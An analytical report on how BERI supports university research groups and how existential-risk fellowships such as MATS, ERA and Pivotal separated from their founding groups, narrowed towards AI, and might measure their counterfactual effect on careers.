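When BERI buys a computing server for a laboratory, the university may not know about it, and so may not have checked its security, insured it or agreed who owns it. This matters because BERI has a lot of equipment, worth $558,739 at the end of 2023. Code can also raise ownership problems. When an engineer employed by BERI and a doctoral student write a program together, the university may have a claim to the student's part but not the engineer's.

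Outside help may also weaken the pressure on a university to fix its procedures, because its most influential researchers no longer have a reason to complain.

BERI has reasonable answers to some of this. A caterer or an illustrator poses little risk to a university, and Kone's testimonial shows that at least one administrator was glad of the help. Funders can also keep part of a project inside the university. According to Longterm Wiki, in February 2024 Open Philanthropy recommended $713,000 for BERI to develop standards for managing AI risks, and a separate grant for related work by Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity. The university could then supervise its own part as usual, although staff on a joint project may not always know which part they are working on.

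Outside help also has a limit. Grantable, a database of grants compiled from tax filings, lists Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute among the purposes of a $1.6 million grant to BERI in 2021. BERI could hold money for the institute, but it couldn't settle the dispute with Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy that preceded the institute's closure.

The simplest protection is for the group to tell its department what BERI will do. A one-page agreement could cover who owns equipment and code, who insures visitors, and which spending must still go through the university. The university should still review anything involving human subjects, students' data or dangerous biological work, whoever pays for it.

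### A few donors

By July 2022, Tallinn, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had together given BERI about $11.9 million, according to figures from the EA Forum. BERI's total income since 2017 was then between $15.6 million and $22.4 million, so these three had supplied at least half. Tallinn is also a major source of the fund's money, so those two donors aren't fully separate.

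Later figures are harder to interpret. Grantable found $19.6 million in grants to BERI from 2020 to 2024, $12.9 million of it from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Many donors, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund, keep charitable accounts at that foundation, so the $12.9 million could reflect the decisions of one person or several.

The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 exposed BERI to another danger, which is that creditors of a bankrupt company can try to recover its gifts, even from charities that accepted them in good faith. FTX's founders had financed the Future Fund, which had given BERI at least $100,000. In February 2024 BERI announced that it had returned all its FTX money after a settlement, which probably explains most or all of the $389,745 in returned grants on its 2023 accounts. Research groups can take some comfort that BERI handled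 the dispute, but before spending a grant, a group would want to know whether BERI could take any repayment out of the group's other funds.

Donor restrictions protect the groups to some extent, because BERI can't properly use a gift for CHAI to pay a bill for Stanford. At the end of 2023, donors had restricted $5.42 million of BERI's $6.12 million in net assets to specific purposes, leaving less than $700,000 unrestricted. BERI can't use the restricted money to keep its own office running, so if general donations stopped, a group could have plenty of money at BERI but no staff there to spend it.

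### Two people and a hundred groups

One person ran BERI until 2023. In July 2022, Bernath wrote in *BERI is hiring a Deputy Director* that the deputy would be the charity's first core staff hire in three years. Elizabeth Cooper took the job the following spring, bringing the core staff to two. By October 2024 Cooper was helping to look for a new deputy, and in 2026 Cooper, now executive director, was looking for another, in the third search for the post in under four years.

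BERI also used the 2026 advertisement to look for Cooper's successor. It wanted someone who could run the organisation alone within one to two years, and offered $110,000 to $150,000. The post combined accounting, international compliance, sponsorship agreements, legal coordination, hiring and direct help to the groups. BERI estimated that a larger organisation would divide this work among five or six people.

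Cooper recorded spending 35% of working time as deputy on direct support for the groups, and in one two-week period logged 80 separate pieces of work lasting between one minute and two and a half hours. In a 40-hour week, 35% is 14 hours, or about seven minutes for each of 115 collaborations. If the director does as much, each gets about fifteen minutes. Most groups don't need anything in a given week, and the staff placed inside the larger ones do a lot themselves. But a few urgent problems at once, such as a late payroll in one country and a contract dispute in another, could easily use up everybody's time.

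About half of the work at BERI was unplanned, which makes it difficult to hand over. Much of what a successor needs to know, such as which banks reject which payments or what a donor agreed to over the phone, may exist only in someone's memory. Cooper had a background in finance and took on more of the accounting than anyone had expected, so a successor without that background would leave a gap even if they were better at everything else.

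BERI has at least recognised the risk. It advertised for a successor before the director left, allowed up to two years for the handover, and planned to hire several more people within 12 months. It also wanted a deputy who builds systems rather than relying on memory. Bernath, a former director, is on the board and still available to answer questions.

A group that depends on BERI can protect itself by keeping copies of its contracts and an up-to-date record of its balance, finding out who can approve payments when the director is ill, and asking in writing where its money and staff would go if BERI closed. Interruptions to salaries and visas would do the most harm, so a group with a choice might leave those with the university and use BERI for purchases and short projects.

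## When a programme leaves its university or founding group

MATS, the AI safety training programme, began in 2021 under SERI's name, with BERI handling the money. It was BERI's largest project in 2023, but left at the start of 2024 and is now a separate charity with a larger income than BERI's. The Cambridge and Swiss fellowships have also left the groups that founded them, while SERI's own summer fellowship has stayed at Stanford.

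| | CERI fellowship to ERA | SERI MATS to MATS | CHERI to Pivotal | SERI's fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 13 December 2022 | Left SERI in the second half of 2023, and BERI at the start of 2024 | 3 April 2024 | Has not left |
| Stated reason | Confusion among the "-ERI" names; freedom to run the programme elsewhere | None in the grant records | Work no longer confined to Switzerland; few specialists there | |
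| Legal form afterwards | Sponsored project of Rethink Priorities, later a registered charity | US public charity with a UK company | Organisation with two co-directors; no new legal form announced | Programme in a Stanford centre |
| Main gain | Paid staff and several programmes | Room to grow | Daily contact with other researchers | Professors who stay; freedom to cover every risk |
| Main loss | Its place in a student group | Any formal tie to a university | Its role as a local way in for Swiss students | Applicants from outside Stanford |

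### What the Cambridge name was worth

Chris Leong, the first reader to comment on ERA's launch, would have kept "Cambridge" in the organisation's name. Leong thought people in effective altruism tend to underrate prestige, and that prestige mattered more than some confusion over initials. Shiralkar replied the next day that the freedom to move outweighed the loss of the Cambridge name.

The number of applications barely changed, from 650 in 2022 to 631 in 2023. Leong could still be right, because the summer programme was still called the ERA Cambridge Fellowship, and applicants probably looked at that name first. In practice, Shiralkar followed about half of Leong's advice, and ERA has made little use of its freedom. It has held a conference in London and helped to organise a forum in Las Vegas, but its main fellowship is still in Cambridge and still has the city in its name.

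ERA also replaced some of what it had given up by making agreements with parts of the university. In its 2024 call, it named three Cambridge research centres as collaborators and offered fellows rooms at Emmanuel College. By August 2025 it listed a partner in Oxford, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. An independent programme can gain a good deal of academic credibility this way, but it has to renew the arrangements as people and priorities change.

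MATS gave up its link with Stanford altogether and kept growing. According to MATS's *Summer 2025*, it isn't formally part of UC Berkeley either, although it sometimes supports mentors there, and it doesn't give fellows student cards. Few applicants seem to mind, because they apply to work with particular researchers, many of them at AI companies. A university's name adds little to that, though it would matter more to a programme with unknown mentors.

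### Rethink Priorities as host and probable employer

ERA needed a legal body once it left the student group, and by 2023 its fiscal sponsor, Rethink Priorities, was providing one. In *Introducing the Insights of an ERA Forum Sequence*, Shiralkar (2023) credited Rethink Priorities' Special Projects team with a lot of operational help.

Rethink Priorities was probably also the fellows' legal employer. ERA called their pay a salary. Gideon Futerman, who managed the climate projects, invited members of a geoengineering mailing list to apply, and the link led to Rethink Priorities' careers page (Futerman, *Existential Risk Alliance Summer Research Fellowship*, 2023). Rethink Priorities could have advertised the jobs while somebody else signed the contracts, but ERA had existed for only three months, and it is hard to see who else would have signed.

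The sponsor could hire staff and handle visa applications, which a new project could not. Impala's *Rethink Priorities*, a profile of the charity, reports that the Special Projects team took on 71 staff for its projects, 42 of whom it had recruited itself, and handled 20 visa applications in Britain and the United States. ERA could therefore bring roughly 30 fellows into paid work seven months after the split.

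Sponsors can't take on every project. The same team received 71 expressions of interest and supported 12 projects, about one in six. Some of the 71 may only have been requests for information. Even so, a group that wants to leave its university should get a sponsor's agreement before telling fellows, mentors or the university that it is leaving.

### How MATS outgrew SERI

In November 2021, Open Philanthropy recommended $195,000 for the first MATS cohort. Students would spend two months researching AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. A year later, Open Philanthropy recommended 18 times as much for the third cohort.

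| Cohort | Awarded | To BERI | To AI Safety Support | To MATS itself | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | November 2021 | $195,000 | | | $195,000 |
| 2 | April 2022 | $1,008,127 | | | $1,008,127 |
| 3 | November 2022 | $2,047,268 | $1,538,000 | | $3,585,268 |
| 4 | Mid-2023 | $428,942 | $1,240,840 | | $1,669,782 |
| 5 | November 2023 | $2,641,368 | $732,631 | | $3,373,999 |
| 6 and 7 | May and June 2024 | | $2,381,609 | $3,382,029 | $5,763,638 |

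BERI was the only recipient of funding for the first two cohorts, including the $1,008,127 that Open Philanthropy recommended for the second. From the third cohort, Open Philanthropy split the money between BERI and AI Safety Support, another charity that helps researchers in the field. The totals are slightly too low because they exclude funding for the programme's London extension. Conjecture, an AI company in London, received $457,380 from Open Philanthropy for office space and operations, and another $245,000 in April 2023, according to Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS (2023)* (2023).

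Growth was not steady, and the fourth cohort's grants came to less than half of the third's. The fall looks steepest at BERI, whose grant shrank by four-fifths, while AI Safety Support received nearly as much as before. *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (Rocket, Gil and colleagues, 2023) confirms that money was tight. MATS had 60 scholars and 15 mentors that summer, and allocated places by how much good it expected each extra scholar to do with a particular mentor.

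The programme appears to have separated from SERI between June and December 2023. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI MATS 4.0* (2023) dates the fourth cohort's grant, which still names SERI, to June. In November, Open Philanthropy described the programme as a collaboration between BERI and AI Safety Support, and by December the programme's organisers were calling it "formerly SERI MATS".

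MATS most likely left SERI because the two had little left in common. Only 30% of the summer 2023 scholars were students, and most of the cohort worked in an office in Berkeley, across the bay from Stanford. BERI, AI Safety Support and Conjecture had received the grants, so Stanford didn't have to hand over an account or a payroll. SERI had mainly contributed its name and some early contacts. According to MATS, Ryan Kidd, who co-founded the programme and now runs it, had previously done alignment research for SERI.

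Leaving BERI took more work, since BERI held money for MATS. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists the transfers. On 29 January 2024 BERI sent the new charity $1,000, presumably to check that the account worked, and four days later it sent $499,000. Two payments of $500,000 came in May and June, and another $450,000 in March 2025. If this was all money that donors had given BERI for MATS, the handover took a little over 13 months. Other projects leaving a sponsor should agree beforehand on a schedule for transferring the balance, and keep enough cash to pay staff in the meantime.

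Open Philanthropy made its first grant to MATS Research, the new charity, in June 2024. In May it had given AI Safety Support $2,381,609 for the same two cohorts, according to its *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024), so the old and new arrangements overlapped. This was sensible, because a mistake at the new charity would not have stopped the whole summer programme.

By 2026 MATS was far larger than the other fellowships. According to *Where do MATS alumni go?*, each cohort has about 120 fellows and 100 mentors. MATS (2026) announced its first autumn cohort as part of a move to three cohorts a year. At 120 fellows each, that would be 360 fellows a year, compared with the 446 MATS counted in its first four years.

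MATS is more legally independent than it was under SERI and BERI, but hardly more financially independent. Its listed cash donations for 2025 come to about $20.9 million, of which Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures gave 96%. It also accepts computing credits and software access from AI companies, including an estimated $120,000 worth from OpenAI in March 2026. Fellows who study the risks of these companies' products need access to them, but MATS would be in an awkward position if a fellow's findings seriously embarrassed a company that supplied the tools and employed some of the mentors.

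### From Geneva to London

When CHERI became Pivotal, one reader asked why the fellowship was moving to London, which already had so many similar projects. The reader could see that the move would improve networking and access to mentors, but thought that London was less neglected than mainland Europe and that Pivotal would be harder to tell apart from ERA and MATS.

Pivotal Research largely agreed with these points. It moved its fellowship, but not the organisation itself, mainly because few people in Switzerland worked on global catastrophic risks. Mentors' location mattered less, since most would meet their fellows online anyway. Pivotal had also learned from running fellowships outside the main centres that they are a poor way to build a new centre, because they last only a season and most people leave afterwards.

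A summer programme alone will not turn a city into a research centre. Ten students in Geneva may learn a great deal, but in September they go back to their universities or to jobs elsewhere, and next year's organisers start again. A local community can form only once some other body employs people there all year.

In London, Pivotal's fellows work at the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared office that in 2024 also housed the safety-testing company Apollo Research and the MATS extension. Kidd co-founded the office and advises Pivotal. The fellows gained many more colleagues, but the same few people help to run several of the programmes.

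Pivotal now has about 25 fellows in a cohort, compared with ten places planned for CHERI's first summer. Häberli and colleagues count 129 alumni from seven cohorts. Pivotal has advertised through Harvard's careers office and offered to help with travel from the United States. It paid $100 in 2024, and $1,000 in 2026, to anyone who referred a successful applicant. The increase suggests that Pivotal competes hard for the best candidates even though it rejects 97% of applicants.

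Swiss students have probably lost the most. They can still apply, but the programme is open to everyone, and CHERI's advertisements in university newsletters had reached people who weren't looking for a fellowship. A student who might have tried six weeks in Geneva out of curiosity is less likely to compete for a nine-week place in London.

### What SERI kept by staying

SERI still offered its fellowship only to Stanford students in 2025 and 2026. According to Stanford University, the 2026 fellows would attend small weekly seminars with specialists in AI, biology, nuclear weapons and climate, and finish with a poster and a presentation.

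The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative also kept its 2026 symposium broad. AI took up about two-fifths of the time for talks and panels, if the opening talk by the AI researcher Stuart Russell is counted. Biodefence took up nearly a quarter, and the rest went to weapons of mass destruction, energy and public attitudes to strategic risks. The initiative's *Proceedings of the 2024 SERI Conference* lists a study of cascading risks, in which one disaster sets off others. A programme on a single risk would have trouble covering that subject.

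Staying at Stanford has limited SERI's size, but SERI doesn't need its own payroll department, visa licence or new office, and Luby was still there to close the symposium six years after the launch. SERI also showed that an initiative can let its fastest-growing project leave without shutting down or specialising in AI itself.

### From four risks to one

ERA's fellowship covered all four main risks until 2024, when ERA narrowed it to AI. The summer 2026 call had three AI tracks: technical safety, governance, and technical governance, which covers tools for tasks such as checking that countries keep to an agreement. ERA ran a separate fellowship on AI and biosecurity at the same time.

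Pivotal limited itself to AI and biosecurity in 2024, and the next year it narrowed the biosecurity part to projects that also involved AI (Häberli and Räuker 2025, *Applications Open*).

In a note at the end of its 2024 call, ERA explained that it wanted to concentrate on "an increasingly capable emerging technology". Moritz von Knebel, who had managed its AI governance fellows the summer before, pointed out that this description had also fitted AI in 2023, and asked what had changed. ERA's two main reasons were that Cambridge had exceptional AI researchers, some in the same building as ERA, and that ERA's AI alumni had done especially well. Four of the six alumni stories on its website were about fellows working on AI safety.

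Von Knebel found neither convincing. The Cambridge centres had been there for years, and by the same logic ERA should have covered every risk, because the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk was nearby. There had also been more AI fellows, and they were considerably more senior on average, so they would have found jobs more easily whatever ERA did. A former research manager for climate change added that ERA had only had seven climate fellows, three of whom had been free to take a job for more than three months. In one of the other subjects, three-quarters of the 2022 fellows had since taken or been offered work on AI risk. Their jobs would presumably have been counted as AI successes, although ERA had trained them in another subject.

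The comparison of alumni is therefore weak evidence. ERA had a better argument in the same reply. It said that early-career researchers find it easier to make a difference in AI organisations than in established fields such as nuclear policy. The climate manager mostly accepted this, because there were more junior jobs in AI safety. But the manager wondered whether a fellowship changes much when its fellows might have got those jobs anyway, and knew of rejected applicants who had got them. On balance, the manager thought the argument supported the switch, but was not at all sure.

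### Money, applicants, jobs and events

The grants don't fit very well with the idea that the funder was to blame. In January 2023 Open Philanthropy supported a fellowship on existential risks in general, according to Good Ventures' *Existential Risk Alliance — Cambridge Fellowship (2023)* (2023). The next grant, described in Open Philanthropy's *Existential Risk Alliance Cambridge AI Fellowship*, was £809,000 for a fellowship on AI, almost the same as the £815,760 that Open Philanthropy had originally recommended for the broad 2023 programme.

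Neither grant came from the funder's budget for AI, and SERI got most of its early money from Open Philanthropy without giving up its work on risks other than AI. Still, grant records don't include the conversations that come before an application. ERA's organisers could also see that MATS, which worked only on AI, was receiving millions of dollars. They may have guessed that funding was moving towards AI without anyone telling them.

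Demand from applicants may also have moved ERA towards AI, but ERA doesn't appear to have published its applications by subject. The larger number of AI fellows doesn't show that more people applied to work on AI, because ERA chose how many to accept in each field. A programme with 300 applicants for ten AI places and 20 for five climate places could use demand to justify moving places to AI, but it would need another reason if just as many people had applied for climate.

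Events clearly contributed to the change. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks before ERA announced its launch, too late to affect the plans for 2023 much. By the following winter public interest in AI had grown sharply, and von Knebel, while criticising ERA's reasons, admitted to making the same move, a fairly radical change of focus over the past 12 months.

Jobs are probably the best single explanation for the shift, with ChatGPT accounting for its timing. A fellowship that judges its success by where its alumni work will drift towards the field that is hiring. This is reasonable for the fellows' careers, but hiring is a poor guide to which danger most needs researchers, because a field with serious problems may have few jobs if it lacks money or public attention.

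### What students of other risks lost

ERA recommended the University of Chicago's summer fellowship to people who wanted to work on other risks, and a commenter suggested CHERI. But CHERI announced a new name and narrower subjects two days before ERA's deadline, and by 2026 Chicago was advertising its summer fellowship as an AI safety opportunity.

In 2023 a student interested in reflecting sunlight to cool the planet could get a salary, a room, a mentor and a climate specialist as research manager. Futerman told the geoengineering list that earlier fellows had worked on this topic. From 2024 such a student could apply to SERI if enrolled at Stanford. For students elsewhere, the obvious route was an ordinary university internship, which is fine for learning atmospheric physics but rarely includes a group asking whether the worst outcomes could end civilisation.

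Students of AI also lost contact with people from other fields. The climate manager recalled that many fellows had found this contact useful, and that events on subjects other than AI drew fellows from every subject. For example, a governance researcher interested in how arms control fails could learn a lot over lunch from someone who studies missile treaties. ERA has kept some of that knowledge on its staff. One of the AI governance managers it lists previously worked at the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

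Biosecurity has partly returned as a fellowship subject. Pivotal's Frontier Biodefense Fellowship had places for at least 20 people in August 2026 to work on subjects such as protective equipment and the early detection of outbreaks, and MATS opened a biosecurity track that autumn. The CERI fellow who studied how to spot outbreaks sooner in West Africa would have fitted easily into Pivotal's programme, but would have qualified for ERA's fellowship on AI and biosecurity only if the method used AI. Pivotal offered extensions of up to two months for biosecurity work and up to six months for AI safety.

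Pivotal returned to biodefence partly because it expects AI progress to make biological attacks more likely. It also believes that so few people work on biodefence that a single cohort could make a real difference. The second reason could also apply to nuclear winter or extreme warming, but none of the three independent programmes has brought those subjects back.

A student group can fill part of the gap cheaply. In November 2024 Open Philanthropy recommended £27,363 to the Cambridge Biosecurity Hub for an introductory course and club events, about a thirtieth of ERA's grant for that year. A similar sum would pay for few summer projects on nuclear war, but a student group could use it to keep students interested until they find a supervisor.

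### When the founders graduate

Student leaders have two or three years before they graduate, and a summer fellowship makes the handover harder to time. A Cambridge student who finishes in June has final exams in the same weeks that fellows need contracts, rooms and visas. If the student starts a job in July, the programme loses its leader just as the fellows arrive. A handover in September, after the final reports, works better, and the programme can pay the outgoing leader to stay for the summer if necessary.

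ERA solved the problem by turning its founder's student project into a job. Shiralkar still helps to run it, with a programme director and a director of operations, so ERA has not yet had to replace its founder. The rest of the team has changed almost completely, and all six people who led a subject in 2023 are now former research managers. This turnover is partly built into the job, as ERA's 2025 recruitment document offered research managers renewable six-month contracts. But ERA also asked its new programme manager to pass on good practice from one cohort to the next, and described several posts as routes to more senior ones.

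At Pivotal, Naomi Nederlof, who had directed CHERI, became an adviser. Of the two new directors, Tobias Häberli already ran the programme and Tilman Räuker came from ERA. This was a good combination because Häberli knew the mentors, the accounts and the old mistakes, Räuker had seen another fellowship from the inside, and both could still ask Nederlof for help.

A departing programme can also cause a succession problem for the group it leaves. When the fellowship became ERA, CERI lost its best-funded project and the founder who had built it. The remaining students had to find new reasons for people to join, starting with a project called HackX. Before a split, the two sides should write down who keeps the mailing list, the website, the mentors' details and any leftover money, and at least one experienced organiser should stay with the student group for a term.

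The following checks would suit a student-led fellowship. The successor should do each task alone while the old leader is still available.

| What to hand over | How to test it | Sign that the handover is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Bank account and passwords | The successor makes a payment | Payments wait for a code sent to a graduate's phone |
| Grants and report dates | The successor writes the next report | The funder still writes only to the founder |
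| Registration with the university | The successor files the renewal | Nobody on the committee knows the deadline |
| Mentors | The successor asks three of them to return | They agree only after a message from the founder |
| Application forms and scoring | The successor marks ten old forms and compares the scores | The team designs a new process every year |
| Visas, contracts and housing | The successor takes one fellow through every step | Offers go out later than the year before |
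| Complaints and welfare | Fellows know whom to contact instead of the founder | Several people know about a problem, but none is responsible for it |
| Purpose and past decisions | The successor explains to a newcomer whom the programme is for | Each new leader changes the subject or the audience |

Old application forms contain personal information, so the outgoing team should remove names before using the forms for practice and delete whatever it no longer needs.

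If nobody has agreed to take over by January, the organisers should seriously consider cancelling that summer's fellowship, because skipping a year does less harm than accepting 20 people whom no one has time to look after. They could keep the reading group going and refer the mentors and the most promising students to another programme.

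## Measuring whether fellowships change careers and research

When ERA cited its alumni's careers as a reason for narrowing its fellowship to AI, former research managers replied that these people might have found the same jobs anyway. Neither side could settle the argument, because nobody had tracked a similar group of people who did not get a place. Fellowships still know a fair amount about what their alumni do, but very little about what they would have done without the fellowship. Funders are paying for the difference between these two outcomes, which is called the counterfactual effect.

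### What a programme can count

Papers are the easiest thing to count, but ERA gives no number, saying only that many of its alumni have published in leading journals and at conferences such as NeurIPS, a major machine-learning venue. Papers also take time to publish. In *Where do MATS alumni go?*, all ten respondents from the fifth MATS cohort had published something since the programme, compared with only about 12 of the 33 from the later eighth cohort. A count of papers also leaves out policy briefings and private advice. According to Trinity College, Cambridge, publication wasn't the main aim of ERA's 2023 programme.

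Later jobs are a closer measure of what the programmes want to achieve, but many fellows are students who won't take a permanent job for years. Evaluators also have to decide which jobs count. Oscar Delaney studied the screening of synthetic DNA at CERI in 2022, and ERA's alumni list now places him at the Institute for AI Policy & Strategy. His move is a success if the aim was to train researchers on any large risk, but less clearly so if the aim was to strengthen biosecurity.

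Programmes can ask fellows on the last day whether their plans have changed, but a student who intends in August to work on nuclear policy may be a management consultant two years later. It is also useful for a fellow to discover that research doesn't suit them. In 2023, ERA counted it as a success whether fellows decided to work in the field or made that discovery, and asked readers how it could tell real success from "simply rationalising all positive outcomes". It could have asked fellows before the summer which result they expected, and counted only results that differed from those expectations.

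Programmes could easily test fellows' knowledge, but they usually ask fellows how much they think they learned. The best sign that a fellow's research mattered is that other people used it, but this is also the hardest to trace. In ERA's *Alumni outcomes*, a 2025 fellow credits advice from the programme with getting a project called Deep Ignorance in front of people at leading AI companies. A year after sending out a policy briefing, a programme could ask the recipients what they did with it.

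### One questionnaire for three fellowships

SERI, CHERI and CERI gave their fellows the same questionnaires at the beginning, middle and end of their summer 2022 fellowships. Of the 78 fellows, 68 answered at least one questionnaire and 50 (64%) answered the last. To stay anonymous, fellows identified themselves with a code they made up. Many skipped a questionnaire or couldn't reproduce their code, so the organisers could match the first and last answers of only 25 people.

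The most important question was how likely fellows thought they were to spend at least five years in a job closely related to reducing existential risk. The average answer was about 80% at the start, which left little room for an increase, and it did not measurably rise. CHERI's fellows gave lower answers at the start, and their answers changed more, in both directions. One had the largest increase of any fellow, but four became much less likely to choose such a career.

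The answers about research are harder to interpret. Fellows were about as comfortable with doing a year-long research project at the end as at the beginning, with many gaining a little confidence and a few losing a lot. Yet they listed learning to do research among the most valuable parts of the summer, and on average rated their gain in skill at 5.7 out of 10, where 5 meant the gain they would expect from an academic internship of the same length. Ten weeks on a difficult project may make someone better at research but less sure of themselves, or fellows may have overrated their gains because they enjoyed the summer.

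As a check, the organisers also asked how comfortable fellows would be running an entrepreneurial project, which the fellowships weren't designed to teach. Confidence in that rose more than confidence in research at all three programmes. Some of the change in any such survey may therefore come from fellows being a few months older.

The survey's clearest result is about contacts. Fellows who spent at least part of the programme together in person could name about ten others they would feel comfortable asking for a career favour, while fully remote fellows could name four. The gap is large, although the remote fellows may have differed in other ways.

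The fellowships also changed how people spent the summer. Without a place, fellows would most likely have taken an ordinary internship, studied or done research alone, worked elsewhere in effective altruism, or done nothing related to a career. So the programmes probably produced research that wouldn't otherwise have existed, even if they changed few long-term plans.

### Chicago's newcomers and Cambridge's shortlist

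The Chicago School of Existential Risk ran its own survey that summer because its fellowship had started before its organiser heard about the joint survey. Fellows who had not known about existential risk came to consider it much more important. Many also wrote that they now intended to work on it, which they had not said when asked the same question earlier. The organiser did not report averages, the number of respondents or the response rate.

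Shiralkar called the result very promising, and thought Cambridge's results might differ because it had enough applicants to pick people who were already involved. The selection problem is that a programme choosing the most committed of many applicants will have impressive alumni even if it does nothing for them. A programme for newcomers will lose more participants to other careers, but it may be why the rest stayed.

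The Chicago students' enthusiasm may have faded soon afterwards, and they may have told the organisers what they thought the organisers wanted to hear. The contrast shows why the share of alumni who stay in the field is a poor way to compare the two programmes, though it doesn't show that Chicago did more good.

In 2023, ERA guessed from personal contact and quick web searches that about 80% of its earlier alumni were doing relevant work and about 60% were doing direct research. It had little confidence in these figures, partly because most of the alumni were still studying. At the start of their summer, the 2022 fellows had also given themselves roughly an 80% chance of doing relevant work. If both figures are right, the fellowships may not have changed most fellows' careers. The comparison is rough, because the prediction came from fellows on three programmes and concerned five years of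 work. They also made it after winning a place, so they may already have been counting on the programme's help.

### Alumni figures from 2025 and 2026

ERA says it has supported more than 200 fellows, and its outcomes page names 27 alumni with their employers. ERA chose alumni who work on risks from frontier AI, so a former fellow working in nuclear policy wouldn't appear. The page doesn't give the share of all fellows who went on to such work. Lists like this also go out of date quickly, and this one places Claire Dennis at the Centre for the Governance of AI in one section and at Microsoft in another.

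Dennis was one of six alumni ERA profiled in 2023. ERA warned that the profiles were neither proof of impact nor a representative sample. Three of the six, including Dennis and Iyngkarran Kumar, are on the current list. Kumar thought it "highly likely" that the job Kumar then held depended on the fellowship. A funder can learn more from a statement like that than from a job title, but ERA chose whom to profile. ERA would need a comparison group to support the "high counterfactual impact" it claimed when hiring staff.

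Pivotal names some of its alumni's employers and three organisations that alumni founded, but it doesn't report what share of alumni work in the field. Fellows rate the programme 8.8 out of 10. Häberli and colleagues say such scores would be easy to game and aren't the same as research impact.

Pivotal's figures on extensions show why readers should check which group a percentage refers to. Pivotal wrote in one advertisement that 70% of the fellows who applied for an extension had received one, and in another that about 70% of recent fellows had continued on extensions. If 20 fellows in a cohort of 25 applied, the first figure would mean 14 people and the second 17 or 18. The advertisements may describe different cohorts, but a reader could easily take the two figures for the same result.

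MATS has published more on its outcomes than the other fellowships. In 2025, 123 alumni answered its survey, a little over a quarter of the fellows from its first four years. *Where do MATS alumni go?* warns that successful alumni were more likely to reply. Its job figures are also hard to interpret, because 94% of respondents in the latest cohort are counted as working at an AI safety organisation and 100% at a leading AI company. Either the categories overlap or the responses were coded incorrectly.

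When MATS alumni explained how the programme had helped them, 32 mentioned better skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. Better skills can add to the field's research, while a stronger CV may only help one good candidate get a job over another. A stronger CV also saves employers some of the work of finding good candidates.

An earlier MATS survey, which 46% of alumni answered, asked directly what would have happened without the programme. Of those who answered the question about a publication, 78% said it "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, but this combined figure doesn't show how many chose each answer. The survey also found that 30% would have taken part without a stipend, and people that keen might well have found another way into the field.

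In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay examined the profiles of 647 current and former fellows from nine programmes. About 80% still seemed to work in AI safety, but Clay judged this quickly, with help from AI tools and no formal definition. The data on movement between programmes are more reliable. Of 84 people from ERA, 17 had gone on to another fellowship, and 13 people had attended both ERA and the Centre for the Governance of AI. If one of those 13 now has a good job, both programmes can list it as a success, so a funder who added up the programmes' results would count that person twice.

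Coefficient Giving has instead asked people already in the field what brought them there. This avoids relying on programmes' own accounts of their effects, but it misses people whom a programme put off joining the field. Coefficient Giving has also studied MATS in detail but has not published the results. Publishing even a shortened version would let other programmes learn from the method.

### Thirty fellows and six added researchers

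Suppose a programme has 30 fellows and 18 of them work in the field three years later. If 12 of those 18 would have done so without it, the programme added six researchers. Its success rate is 60%, but its effect is six people out of 30, or 20%.

The cost per added researcher is C ÷ (A − B), where C is the programme's cost, A is the number of alumni who enter the field, and B is the number of those alumni who would have entered without the programme. ERA's 2023 programme cost roughly £21,000 per fellow. At £21,000 each, a hypothetical programme with 30 fellows would cost £630,000.

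| Would have entered anyway | Researchers added | Cost per added researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 18 | 12 | £52,500 |
| 9 of 18 | 9 | £70,000 |
| 12 of 18 | 6 | £105,000 |
| 15 of 18 | 3 | £210,000 |
| 17 of 18 | 1 | £630,000 |

The organisers know that 18 participants entered the field, but they have to guess the number in the first column, and a plausible change in that guess quadruples the cost per added researcher. Suppose a second programme admits 30 newcomers and only nine enter the field, but eight of them would never have considered it without the programme. The second programme adds more researchers than the first, even though its success rate is half as high.

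The field's gain also depends on who would otherwise have filled the posts. If three of the first programme's six added researchers took posts that equally good candidates would have filled, the field gained only three people, at a cost of £210,000 each.

A fellowship can also add years of work by helping people start sooner. MATS, for example, says its main goal is to get talented people into AI safety as fast as possible, including some who would have come anyway. Suppose the six added researchers each work for five years, and the other 12 each start a year earlier than they would have. The programme has then produced 42 extra years of work at £15,000 each, compared with 30 years at £21,000 each if only the added researchers are counted. Whether a year's head start is worth as much as a year from someone new depends on how soon the research is needed.

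Sam Holton's assessment of AI Safety Camp, which costs less than most programmes, uses a figure of about $30,000 per new researcher. If each new researcher does the equivalent of ten years of good work, $1 million funds 333 years of work. Holton found this close to another estimate, for a course run by the Center for AI Safety. But the camp attracts people who are already interested, and the assessment accepted that some of them may not have needed it. The two estimates could be close because both make the same optimistic guess.

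### Better comparisons

In 2026, none of 17 AI safety training programmes, including ERA and MATS, had published a comparison of its fellows with rejected applicants or any other similar group. Most programmes already have much of the data they would need for this, because they score applicants and keep their contact details. The costs below are rough estimates for a programme with about 30 fellows.

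| Design | Main cost | Who has done it |
|---|---|---|
| Survey fellows before and after | A few days of staff time, mostly spent on reminders | SERI, CHERI, CERI and Chicago in 2022 |
| Share one questionnaire across programmes | Agreeing on the questions and dates | SERI, CHERI and CERI in 2022 |
| Have outsiders mark research plans from the first and last weeks | About £1,600 | Apparently nobody |
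| Follow rejected applicants near the cut-off | About 40 hours for 80 people, plus work on consent | None of the 17 |
| Draw lots among near-equal applicants | Less choice for mentors; a year or more of waiting | None of the 17 |

A before-and-after survey can't separate the programme's effect from the effects of everything else that happened that summer, but it could be run much better than it was in 2022. An outside person could give each fellow a number and keep the list of names, so that fellows don't have to remember a code. Paying fellows £20 each to complete the final form would cost £600.

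Programmes that ask the same questions can learn from their differences, such as whether fellows take part remotely or in person. Shiralkar offered to coordinate with Chicago if its fellowship ran again. Davidovich and Washington, who studied fellowships in many fields for the non-profit IREX, also recommend that evaluators from different programmes work together.

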